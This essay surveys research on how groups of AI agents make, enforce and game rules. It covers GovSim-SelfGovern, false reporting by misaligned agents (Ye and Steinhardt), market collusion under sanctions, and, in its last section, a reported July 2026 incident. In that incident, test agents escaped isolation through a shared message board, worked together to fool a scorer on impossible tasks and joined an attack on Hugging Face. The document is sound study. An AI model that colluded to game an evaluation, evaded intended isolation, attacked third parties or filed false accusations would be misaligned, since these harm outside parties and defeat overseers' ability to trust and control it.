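The original GovSim let agents discuss their fishing and then choose how much to catch. Gupta and colleagues note that reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount improved cooperation. But agents could still ignore what the group had agreed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, which turns agreements into laws that the game enforces.

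Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs 7 units a round, from its catch or its savings, and starves if it falls short. After each harvest, the agents go through the following steps:

1. They discuss possible rules, and each may propose one as a short program in the language Python. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member.
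2. The game runs the program in a "sandbox", a copy of the current situation in which mistakes do no damage. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing or set a catch limit too low to live on. The agent has two attempts to repair a rejected law.
3. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately, but not the code itself.
4. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it.

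The software records every catch and enforces every law. No agent has to give anything up to punish a violator, so the second-order free-rider problem doesn't arise. The experiment tests whether agents can write and pass good laws when they don't have to enforce them.

Rehm created three levels of scarcity. With abundance, the lake holds 100 units of fish and can supply 50 a round, well above the 35 that five agents need. Under "duress", the capacity is 65, and all five can survive only if they save part of the early surplus. Under "fatal" scarcity, the capacity is 56. Four agents can then take 28 units and leave 28, which double to 56 again. Five agents take 35 and leave 21, which grow to 42. The next harvest leaves 7, which grow to 14 by the third round, less than the five agents need.

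Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, played each version five times. The table shows the share of runs that reached the last round without anyone starving.

| | No laws | Agents could pass laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

The evidence that laws improved results under abundance is weak. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.035, or 0.211 after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made. The effect also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

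### What helped when there was too little

Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity: letting agents use extended reasoning when they proposed laws and made decisions, letting one agent enact laws without a vote, and starting the treasury with 100 units instead of none. The last column of the table follows from Rehm's figures and covers only the runs that lasted all 12 rounds with at least one member left.

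| Condition | No starvation | Members left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 1.8 |
| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 2.2 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 1.7 |
| Majority vote, treasury of 100 | 27.5% | 4.3 |

An agent that the others remove does not count as starved. All eleven successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, and the runs that lasted to the end kept about two agents on average, although a well-managed lake could have fed four. With the treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The lake falls short by 7 units a round once its capacity has fallen, so the treasury's 100 units can cover the gap for the whole game. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the money, and five of the eight models never succeeded even with the treasury.

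Extended reasoning helped here, raising the share of proposals that passed from 24% to 62%, whereas the reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* cooperated less. The models here are newer, but reasoning also leads agents to different choices in the two games. An agent that works out its best reply in a public goods game will free-ride unless it expects sanctions, while an agent in the shrinking fishery can see that it will starve along with the others if they pass no law.

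The single ruler enacted every removal it considered, so voters' refusal to expel anyone cannot be the whole problem. Rehm points out that rulers also passed fewer laws than voting groups, about 3.3 per run compared with 10.6 for groups with extended reasoning. Testing a ruler with extended reasoning would show whether the lack of a vote or the small number of laws held ruler-led groups back.

### Laws that remove a member

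Without extended reasoning or a treasury, agents often proposed expelling members but almost never agreed to it. Across all three levels of scarcity, 17% of proposals would have removed someone immediately, and 1.6% of these passed. Rehm concludes that the groups failed because of the vote rather than a lack of ideas. But many of the ideas were poor. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named members to expel would have removed two or more, although one departure is enough while the stock is still healthy. Voters could therefore have had good reasons to refuse.

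Only one of those 91 bills passed, and it removed four of the five agents, including its author. Three of those four had voted for it, and the remaining agent survived to the end. The program's comments described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. A sandbox that checks only whether a law runs and respects the budget would not detect this mismatch.

The removal laws that did better took effect only under a condition that the lake had not yet met, so the list of immediate effects showed nobody leaving. To test whether this explained their success, Rehm took one such law from a game and put different versions of it to all eight models. The law limited catches when fish became scarce and removed any agent that still could not meet its needs. When the scarcity threshold was set so that the law applied at once, the ballot named the agent it would remove,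 and 8% of votes were in favour, compared with 55% when the threshold was lower and the ballot listed no effects.

Two-thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons. When Rehm showed voters the full code instead of the summary, support fell for both versions, to 4% and 35%, but the gap remained.

A follow-up test varied the name and the timing separately.

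| | Ballot names the agent | Ballot does not name the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal if fish run low later | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Rehm reads these results as evidence that the form of a choice matters more to agents than their ethical beliefs. This is only partly convincing, because the delayed law is also milder. It removes someone only if the stock falls to 10 units, which may never happen, so a voter can reasonably accept it and still reject an immediate expulsion. In the full games, members were later removed in 24 of the 66 cases where a group had passed a delayed removal law, compared with 28 of the 31 where the ballot had named a victim.

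The effect of naming the threatened agent is harder to justify, because both versions of the delayed law remove the same agent under the same condition, and voters could work out who was at risk from the catches listed on the ballot. Support for a delayed law that threatened the voter itself fell from 54% to 15% when the ballot named the voter. When the law threatened another agent, naming that agent reduced support only from 56% to 51%. Agents that protect themselves only when they see their own name can help pass laws that remove them, and whoever designs the ballot has some control over when that happens.

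Instructions had an even larger effect in a separate test of a simpler law that immediately removed one named agent. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 34% of votes. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also endorsed removal and promised a reward for it, so it did more than change the agents' attitude.

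Another note said that a group could remove an agent only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. Across all levels of scarcity, this note lowered support for removing another agent from 50% to 23%. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered support only to 40%. The proposed law met none of the three requirements, so agents that voted against it may have been following the rule they had just read.

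## Agreeing on violations and trusting reports

In Rehm's fishery, software recorded every catch and applied each law exactly as coded. But agents that punish one another, or report one another to a platform, may disagree about which acts deserve a penalty, and some may falsely accuse their rivals.

### Why agents have to punish the same acts

A free-rider in the five-agent public goods game gains 4 tokens. Suppose two of the other agents are each willing to impose a fine of 3 tokens. If both fine free-riders, a free-rider loses 6 tokens and ends up 2 worse off. If one of them instead fines agents that announce their contributions late, a free-rider that announces on time loses only 3 tokens and still gains 1. Fining everybody would not help either, because a fine deters an act only if agents can avoid the fine by not doing it.

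Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, built a theory of legal order around this problem. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers and can sometimes save money by delivering something worse than a buyer expected. With no courts or police, the buyers can respond only by refusing to buy for a round. Suppose the seller receives 10 for each delivery, normally spends 6 on it, and can save that 6 by cheating. If only the cheated buyer stays away for a round, the seller loses a profit of 4, which is less than the 6 saved, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 8, and cheating is no longer profitable.

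To deter the seller, a buyer therefore has to join a boycott over a wrong done to another buyer, often without being able to tell whether the wrong occurred. A buyer that keeps no stock may regard a short delay as a serious breach, while one with a full warehouse would hardly notice it. The injured buyer can complain, but that doesn't deter a seller who couldn't have predicted the complaint.

Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that tells everyone which acts count as wrongful. Later work calls this a classification institution. It needs no power to punish, because the buyers punish the seller themselves by boycotting. With a shared classification, they can boycott over the same acts, and the seller can know in advance which acts those are.

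Joining a boycott still means giving up a worthwhile purchase. In the model, a buyer joins because staying out would reveal that it no longer considers the institution's rulings worth supporting. The others would then stop expecting boycotts to work, and the seller would cheat whenever it could. Suppose a proper delivery is worth 15 to a buyer that pays 10, and the seller gets a chance to cheat that buyer in one round out of ten. Skipping a purchase costs the buyer about 3.5. If the institution condemns half of the acts that the buyer considers wrongful, deterrence is worth 0.75 per round to the buyer, which makes up for the skipped purchase within five rounds. If the institution condemns only one in twenty, making up for it takes 47 rounds.

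Hadfield and Weingast use this reasoning to explain why legal systems tend to have general, stable rules and procedures open to everyone. Buyers who expect the rulings to fail to reflect their interests, or to change unpredictably, have little reason to give anything up to support them.

The argument depends on two buyers who must both take part. In a market with a hundred buyers, one buyer's absence would hardly weaken a boycott, so each could leave it to the others and the second-order free-rider problem would return. The model also shows that such an order can last once it exists, but not how it could begin.

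### Normative competence

In recent work, Gillian Hadfield asks what AI agents would need to take part in an order like this. She calls the necessary ability "normative competence", which involves noticing sanctions, working out which acts provoked them and changing one's behaviour accordingly. An agent with this ability could join a group whose rules its developers had never heard of.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes a way to measure this. An agent is highly competent if, across many possible communities, it does almost as well as an agent that knew each community's rules from the start. No agent can do this where the only way to discover a rule is to break it, so agents also need somewhere to ask what the rules are.

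The essay gives the example of an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. Another supplier has lost a tax case in a lower court, and a third offers a bribe. Written instructions can't cover every such case, so the essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards, supply examples and answer agents' questions while they work.

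Competence does not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent that predicts sanctions well can also predict when nobody will notice a violation. The essay therefore measures compliance separately, by counting the punishable acts an agent commits, whether or not anyone punishes them.

It also proposes that AI agents refuse to do business with lawbreakers. Otherwise, as AI agents replace human trading partners, people would have less to lose by breaking the law. But if thousands of purchasing agents relied on the same institution, a firm could lose most of its customers at once because of one mistaken ruling.

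### Agents that learned to punish

Before most of this research moved to language models, several experiments used agents that learned by trial and error. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained populations of 12 agents to gather berries, eight at a time. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, later berries were worth only 1 point to that agent. This delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry had harmed them.

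Agents could also zap each other with a beam, which took 20 points from the attacker and 35 from the target. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, and the other agents could see the change but the offender could not. An agent that zapped the offender gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Other populations had a second taboo, on a harmless berry.

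The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and the group then earned more even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Adding a second, pointless taboo raised group earnings further, but only in the middle of training. It gave agents more violations to practise punishing early in training, and punishing works the same way whatever the rule. Once agents punished reliably, offenders could more easily connect the penalty with the berry they had just eaten.

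LLM agents already know how to criticise or report somebody, so they should need less of this practice. An extra rule might still help by providing regular violations. Without regular violations, players in Axelrod's simulation lost their willingness to punish.

The experiment left out the disagreements that Hadfield and Weingast worried about, because the program defined what counted as a violation and marked the offender. Köster and colleagues compare this with medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly label an act unlawful but ordinary citizens had to punish it. The program also rewarded agents for punishing, so there was no second-order free-rider problem.

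In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents work out for themselves what counted as a violation. Each agent trained a classifier on a public record of who had zapped whom, who had held back, and what the potential punisher had seen. The classifier predicted whether the group would disapprove of a given act. The agent then received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty for zapping at other times.

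In one of the two games, agents could replant berry bushes in red, green or blue. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents preferred red and half green, and all preferred eating to planting. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more than groups without it. They didn't punish less, so the gain must have come from better-targeted punishment.

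Some groups settled on blue, which was nobody's favourite. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and zapped those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it. Agreeing on a rule made punishment effective but did not ensure that the rule was good.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested variations in the second game, where agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the public record. The gains also faded unless the researchers froze the classifiers early in training. One possible explanation is that once a group had suppressed an act, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped recognizing it as a violation. A community of agents may therefore need a lasting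 record of its past rulings.

### Finding out whose rulings count

A newcomer to a group may encounter several sources of rules, some of which everybody ignores. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave an agent built on GPT-4 a way to tell which sources people follow. The agent arrives in a farming village called Skymeadow, instructed only to be a good citizen. One or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest, and villagers criticise those who harvest the wrong one.

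Before acting, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It considers a possible action, such as picking apples.
2. It predicts whether the villagers would criticise that action.
3. It predicts whether each chieftain would.
4. It gives more weight to chieftains whose rulings match the villagers' criticism and less to the others.
5. It chooses an action that the chieftains with the most weight would accept.

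If each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, for instance, three mismatches would leave an eighth of the original weight. The method needs no information about titles or election results. A chieftain has authority if the villagers punish according to what the chieftain says.

In one experiment, the village had a single chieftain whom everyone ignored. With five villagers to learn from, the agent with the module almost entirely stopped following the chieftain, while an ordinary GPT-4 agent often kept obeying despite the criticism. With only one villager, the agent with the module often obeyed too. In another experiment, several chieftains competed and the villagers all followed the same one. The agent with the module harvested that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time, while the ordinary agent often did not consistently choose it.

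These villagers were simple programs that never disagreed with one another, and each setting had only three trials. The researchers told the agents that the village did better if everyone picked the same kind of fruit, but the choice had no effect on the harvest. The experiment therefore shows that the module helps an agent fit in, not that fitting in makes the village richer. In a group of cheats that punishes honest members, a newcomer with the same module would learn to cheat.

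### Conventions and committed minorities

LLM agents can also reach agreement without a chieftain. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and each picks a name for the same thing. They succeed if the names match, and they use their memory of earlier meetings to guess what the next partner will choose. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that populations of LLM agents playing this game settle on a shared name by themselves. A large enough minority that keeps using a different name can then overturn the convention.

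A simple calculation shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose each agent in a large population remembers its last five partners and uses the name that most of them used. If 20% of the population always uses a new name, about 6% of the other agents will have heard it from at least three of their last five partners. They switch, which makes the new name more common, so more agents switch, until nearly everyone uses it. If the committed minority is only 15%, the switching stops when about a fifth of the population uses the new name.

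Experiments with people put the tipping point at around 25%. Estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some changes in language to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

A convention like this falls short of a norm, because an agent gains nothing by breaking it alone, so there is no need for punishment. Agreeing that everyone should contribute would not by itself stop free-riders, who gain by withholding their contribution.

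However, the choice of which acts to punish can itself be a convention. In Skymeadow, agents avoid criticism by following whichever chieftain the others follow. A committed minority that criticised others according to another chieftain's rulings might therefore change what the whole village treats as a violation, though neither study tested this.

### False reports against competitors

Even if agents agree on the rules, they may lie about who broke them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this in three simulated environments, each with written norms based on real policies.

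| Environment | What agents tried to win | Source of the norms | What agents saw of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies | The most popular posts |
| Chatbot services | Votes in one-to-one contests | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | The last opponent's answer |
| Fishery | Fish from a shared stock | A United Nations code for responsible fishing | Everyone's last catch |

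Half of the agents in each run were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of them by training the model Qwen3-Next on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more generally. Ye and Steinhardt gave other agents hostile prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system.

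Agents could report one another for breaking the norms. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run, which lasted up to 15 rounds. In most models of peer punishment, too few agents are willing to punish because doing so leaves them worse off. Here agents lost nothing by reporting and could eliminate a competitor, so they had a reason to report too often.

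The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the norms more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code. In marketing and chatbot services, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, although nobody had taught them to. Some reasoned explicitly about using reports to get rid of competitors, and a few tried to threaten other agents or recruit them to file reports. The system removed norm-abiding agents almost as fast as it removed violators.

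In the fishery, the same agents made mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was strategic, because removing any competitor frees up votes in the other two environments, while removing a heavy harvester protects the fish everybody depends on. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because removing a modest harvester also leaves more fish for the rest. Accurate reporting was also easier in the fishery, where every agent could see what the others had caught. Hiding the catches would help separate the two explanations.

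In marketing and chatbot services, agents whose hostile prompts only told them to win at all costs filed somewhat more false reports than well-behaved agents. They matched the agents trained on bad data only when they were also given hints about misusing the system. In the fishery, the instruction to win alone led to so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in marketing and chatbot services after training on the bad data. More of this training led to more false reports, while adding competitors made no clear difference. In the chatbot environment, every agent's prompt included a reminder to consider its ranking and whether its last opponent deserved a report. Agents without this reminder might misuse the system less often.

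### Weighing reports by the reporter's record

An obvious improvement is to check a report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions and remove the agent only if the model found a clear violation. This helped, but a liar could try again in the next round. In another version, the model removed the reporter if it rejected the report, but this also punished honest agents when they or the model made a mistake.

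The remaining two systems track how reliable each reporter has been. In the basic one, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a reliability of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, its reliability is added to the suspicion against the accused, and the judge checks the accusation once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check. After one rejected report, the newcomer's reliability falls to 1/2, and its next accusation needs support from another report.

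An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. The improved system therefore multiplies the weight of rejected reports and makes each one count for more than the last. With a multiplier of 3, the first rejected report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows the reliability of an agent that lies half the time.

| Confirmed and rejected reports | Basic formula | Every rejection counts as 3 | Escalating penalties |
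|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Without escalation, the agent's reliability levels off, and it keeps some influence no matter how often it lies. With escalation, agents that have each had five reports confirmed and five rejected would together have to file six more reports to trigger one check.

Ye and Steinhardt tested every system in all 12 combinations of the three environments and four kinds of misaligned agent. They scored each system on how well it removed violators while sparing the others. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The middle columns below are for agents trained on bad data.

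| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest score in 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Judge checks every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

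Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the comparison that Ye and Steinhardt highlight, their best system caught the same share of violators as the simplest one but wrongly removed agents at half the rate. It also usually needed fewer checks than having the judge examine every report.

Removing false reporters worked much better when the prompt explicitly told agents to misuse the system. In that case, it scored 6.83 among chatbots, compared with 1.83 for escalating penalties. An agent with low reliability loses its influence but stays in the competition until another agent reports it for a violation that the judge confirms.

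The penalties in the escalating system also differ from the fines in earlier experiments. Agents could see who had been removed, but not whose reports the judge had rejected. They never saw their scores fall, so the lower scores are unlikely to have taught them to be honest. The system protected the group mainly by ignoring unreliable reporters, and nobody has shown that it would discourage them from lying.

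### Reliance on a model as judge

All the systems with checks depend on the judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Ye and Steinhardt chose it because it takes little compute to run. The judge was given the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's stated reason. If it missed a real violation, the violator stayed and the honest reporter was rated less reliable.

The results also depend on a second model, GPT-5 mini, which decided after each run who had really broken the norms. Unlike the judge, it could read the agents' private reasoning. A more thorough check using GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict on 81% to 89% of agents. Where the two differed, GPT-5 mini tended to miss violations rather than flag false ones, so some of the reports the study counts as false may have been true.

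Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the judge, such as by giving a misleading reason for a report or wording an advertisement so that a small model does not flag it. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the judge acts as the classification institution, because its verdicts determine which acts lead to removal. Agents that learn which violations the judge misses have no reason to avoid them, even if the written norms forbid them.

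## Cooperation that harms outsiders

In most of the games described so far, only group members could gain or lose, so more cooperation usually meant a better result. That changes when the group's actions affect outsiders. Suppose that in the five-agent public goods game, each contributed token still becomes three for the group but also takes four from outsiders. If all five agents contribute their 10 tokens, the group gains 100 and the outsiders lose 200. A free-rider spares the outsiders 40 tokens. A fine of 5 for free-riding still makes contributing the better choice for each agent, so it increases the harm to outsiders.

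Enforcement helps a group pursue a shared aim that its members would otherwise undermine by pursuing their own interests. Fines, funds and leaders' powers don't ensure that this aim is good for anyone else. Outsiders usually have no vote on the rules and no way to punish the group, and their losses don't appear in the payoffs that agents compare. Better cooperation among AI agents is therefore not always safer. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, likewise wants tests of cooperation to examine who benefits and who is harmed.

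The tools that help agents cooperate at outsiders' expense can also bind them to rules that people chose, including rules that protect outsiders. For example, each polluter would like to leave compliance with a pollution limit to the others, so agents that could not sustain norms could not sustain that limit either.

Both sides are right about the tools, so the answer depends on whether the rule-makers had a reason to count outsiders' losses, whether the monitor can see those losses, and whether someone acting for the outsiders can penalize or stop the group. A useful test is whether outsiders would gain or lose if enforcement failed. For example, customers gain when a cartel falls apart, while people living downstream lose when a pollution limit is no longer enforced.

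Who counts as an outsider can also change. Agents in GovSim-SelfGovern could vote to expel a member, and some of Ye and Steinhardt's agents used false reports to get rid of competitors.

### Dividing a market

Firms that cooperate can harm their customers. *Institutional AI* tested this with pairs of LLM agents that each ran a firm. Both firms could make the same two products, and in every round they chose how much of each to produce. In this setup, which economists call Cournot competition, the price falls as total output rises. One product cost a firm 40 per unit to make and the other cost 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm.

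The experiment tried to replicate a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of a product was 100 minus half its total output. If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply, it does best by selling 60 units at a price of 70, for a profit of 1,800. But it could earn another 200 by also making 20 units of its rival's product, which would lower that product's price to 60 and reduce the rival's profit by 600. The table shows one firm's profit.

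| | Rival keeps to its own product | Rival makes both |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps to its own product | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Firm makes both | 2,000 | 1,400 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which dividing the market is the cooperative choice. Customers pay 70 if the firms cooperate and 60 if neither does.

The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and to try many different allocations, but did not suggest dividing the market. The agents could not talk to one another. They saw past prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept notes from round to round. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three arrangements.

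The first had no rule. Under the second, the prompt prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned the agents that someone might be monitoring their decisions. Under the third, a program checked the public results for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend it. A firm could recover its good standing by spreading its output across both products. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's.

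The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by comparing it with ordinary competition, in which each firm chooses the most profitable output given the other's. With the costs above, a competing firm devotes about 64% of its output to the product that costs it less to make. One way to reach grade 4, "severe" collusion, is to devote more than about 84% of output to that product.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced public sanctions |
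|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition had no consistent effect. Grok's average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the average for all six pairs. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of sanctions alone was seldom enough.

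*Institutional AI* gives a condition under which sanctions should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

Here *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, a firm earns 1,800 per round by dividing the market and about 1,444 under ordinary competition, so Δ*π* is 356. A 35% fine takes 630, so to deter collusion it would have to follow the evidence at least 56% of the time. A 100% fine would have to follow only about 20% of the time.

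The experiment supports the reply that enforcement can protect outsiders, since the sanctions protected customers by breaking up cooperation between the firms. It is less clear that the fines caused this, because the notices also reminded agents every round that they were being watched and told them how to recover. Repeating the experiment with the same notices but no fines would help to separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

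It is also uncertain how much dividing the market harmed customers. According to *Institutional AI*, Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities the price is 57.5, lower than the 63.3 under ordinary competition. A firm may also specialise simply because it never learned what it could earn from the second product. In the runs without a rule, the two firms together earned 79,829 on average, about what competing firms would earn in 28 rounds. If the runs were longer than that, the firms earned less by dividing the market than they would have by competing. The sanctions clearly reduced specialisation, but concentration and specialisation are only rough measures of harm. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy the program's fixed thresholds without competing.

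### Helping one's own colour

Agents can also harm outsiders by helping only members of their own group. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod showed in 2006 that this favouritism can evolve among agents that cannot plan, learn or remember.

Their grid has 50 by 50 cells, and its edges wrap around. Every agent has a colour, or "tag", which is one of four. It also has two inherited rules, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for neighbours of other colours. "Ethnocentric" agents help only their own colour, "humanitarian" agents help everyone, "selfish" agents help nobody, and "traitorous" agents help only other colours. The grid starts empty, and each cycle has four steps:

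1. A new agent with random traits appears in a random empty cell.
2. Every agent's chance of reproducing is reset to 12%. It then plays the donation game with the agents in the four adjacent cells. Helping a neighbour lowers an agent's chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3.
3. The agents take turns in random order. An agent that succeeds in reproducing places a copy of itself in an adjacent empty cell, if there is one. Each trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
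4. Every agent has a 10% chance of dying.

Late in runs of 2,000 cycles, an average of 75% of agents were ethnocentric, 15% humanitarian, 8% selfish and 2% traitorous. Doubling or halving the main parameters had little effect on these shares.

Offspring appear next to their parents, so agents with the same colour and the same rules form clusters. In one example, two clusters of different colours meet at an empty cell. The agent from each cluster that borders the cell has two neighbours from its own cluster and one from the other. The table shows these two agents' chances of reproducing.

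| Clusters that meet | First cluster's agent | Second cluster's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric and selfish | 16% | 12% |
| Humanitarian and selfish | 15% | 15% |
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 19% | 15% |
| Ethnocentric and ethnocentric | 16% | 16% |
| Humanitarian and humanitarian | 18% | 18% |

In simulations, humanitarian agents compete strongly for about 300 cycles, until the grid fills up and clusters collide. They then lose ground, mostly because ethnocentric agents from other groups accept their help and give none back. Selfish agents account for little of the decline.

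Favouritism therefore becomes the most common strategy on this grid, but cooperation doesn't depend on it. When the simulation excludes ethnocentric agents, humanitarians make up about 84% of the population. A grid with only humanitarians also supports more agents than one with only ethnocentric agents (about 1,707 compared with 1,615), because humanitarians help neighbours of other colours. In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, Bausch (2015) found more cooperation when he removed groups from the model, and found that Hammond and Axelrod's results were sensitive to their assumptions about geography.

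*Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (2016) describes a variant in which agents could move and could respond to others as individuals instead of as members of a group. Ethnocentrism declined as movement increased.

### Agents that recognise copies of themselves

Colour is an unreliable guide to behaviour, since a selfish agent can have the same colour as the neighbours it exploits. Two copies of a language model with the same instructions are much more alike than two agents that share a colour. If copies could recognise and favour one another, and this made them more profitable, users might deploy more of them, and favouritism could spread without any developer intending it.

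The model gives some support to this worry where new copies work alongside existing ones, as when a company expands a team of agents. It applies much less to customers who choose a model from a public ranking, because their agents may never meet. It also does not imply that current LLM agents favour copies of themselves, since Hammond and Axelrod gave some of their agents a rule for helping their own colour and then examined whether it spread.

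In experiments that Tewolde describes, agents received a score for how similar the other player was to them. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or a random control. Agents also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. An agent might therefore get favourable treatment by falsely claiming to be a copy, or agents with little in common might form a group.

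The market experiment showed no sign that agents favoured copies of themselves. Without a rule, pairs of the same model had an average collusion grade of 2.98, and mixed pairs had 3.22. But the published prompt told the agents only that there was one other firm, so they may not have known when they were facing a copy.

Copies of an agent don't necessarily have the same interests. One copy may negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller. If they go easy on each other, one of their owners gets a worse deal. The outsider harmed by their cooperation would then be the person one of them was supposed to serve.

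### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and the contents of a message board.

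OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave messages on shared infrastructure. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main joint aim was to make an automated scorer accept impossible tasks as solved. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

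The agents had clear roles. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents were "owners" of a shared project, and others recruited volunteers for risky experiments. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams with their "exact duplicates". Some agents passed their notes to a successor when they were about to finish.

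The agents also developed rules. An agent could post "HOLD" to make others wait or "VETO" to block a proposal, and some shared files had an owner, the only agent allowed to change them. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate waited, announced a countdown and then replaced a missing file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote each other's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could check who had written a message.

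METR describes no penalties for breaking these rules. The closest thing to a penalty was social pressure. When one agent tried to delay an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, another urged it to "please honor commit" because the results would help hundreds of others. HOLD and VETO were closer to conventions than to norms, in the sense used earlier for file-sharing networks.

METR also did not notice agents free-riding, even though nobody fined them for it. One likely reason is that their interests mostly coincided. A general way to cheat would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, and an agent lost little by sharing what it had found. Many volunteers for risky experiments were nearly out of budget or thought they had already spoiled their own chances. But some gave up more, including one agent with a large remaining budget that agreed to end its run early to help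 the others.

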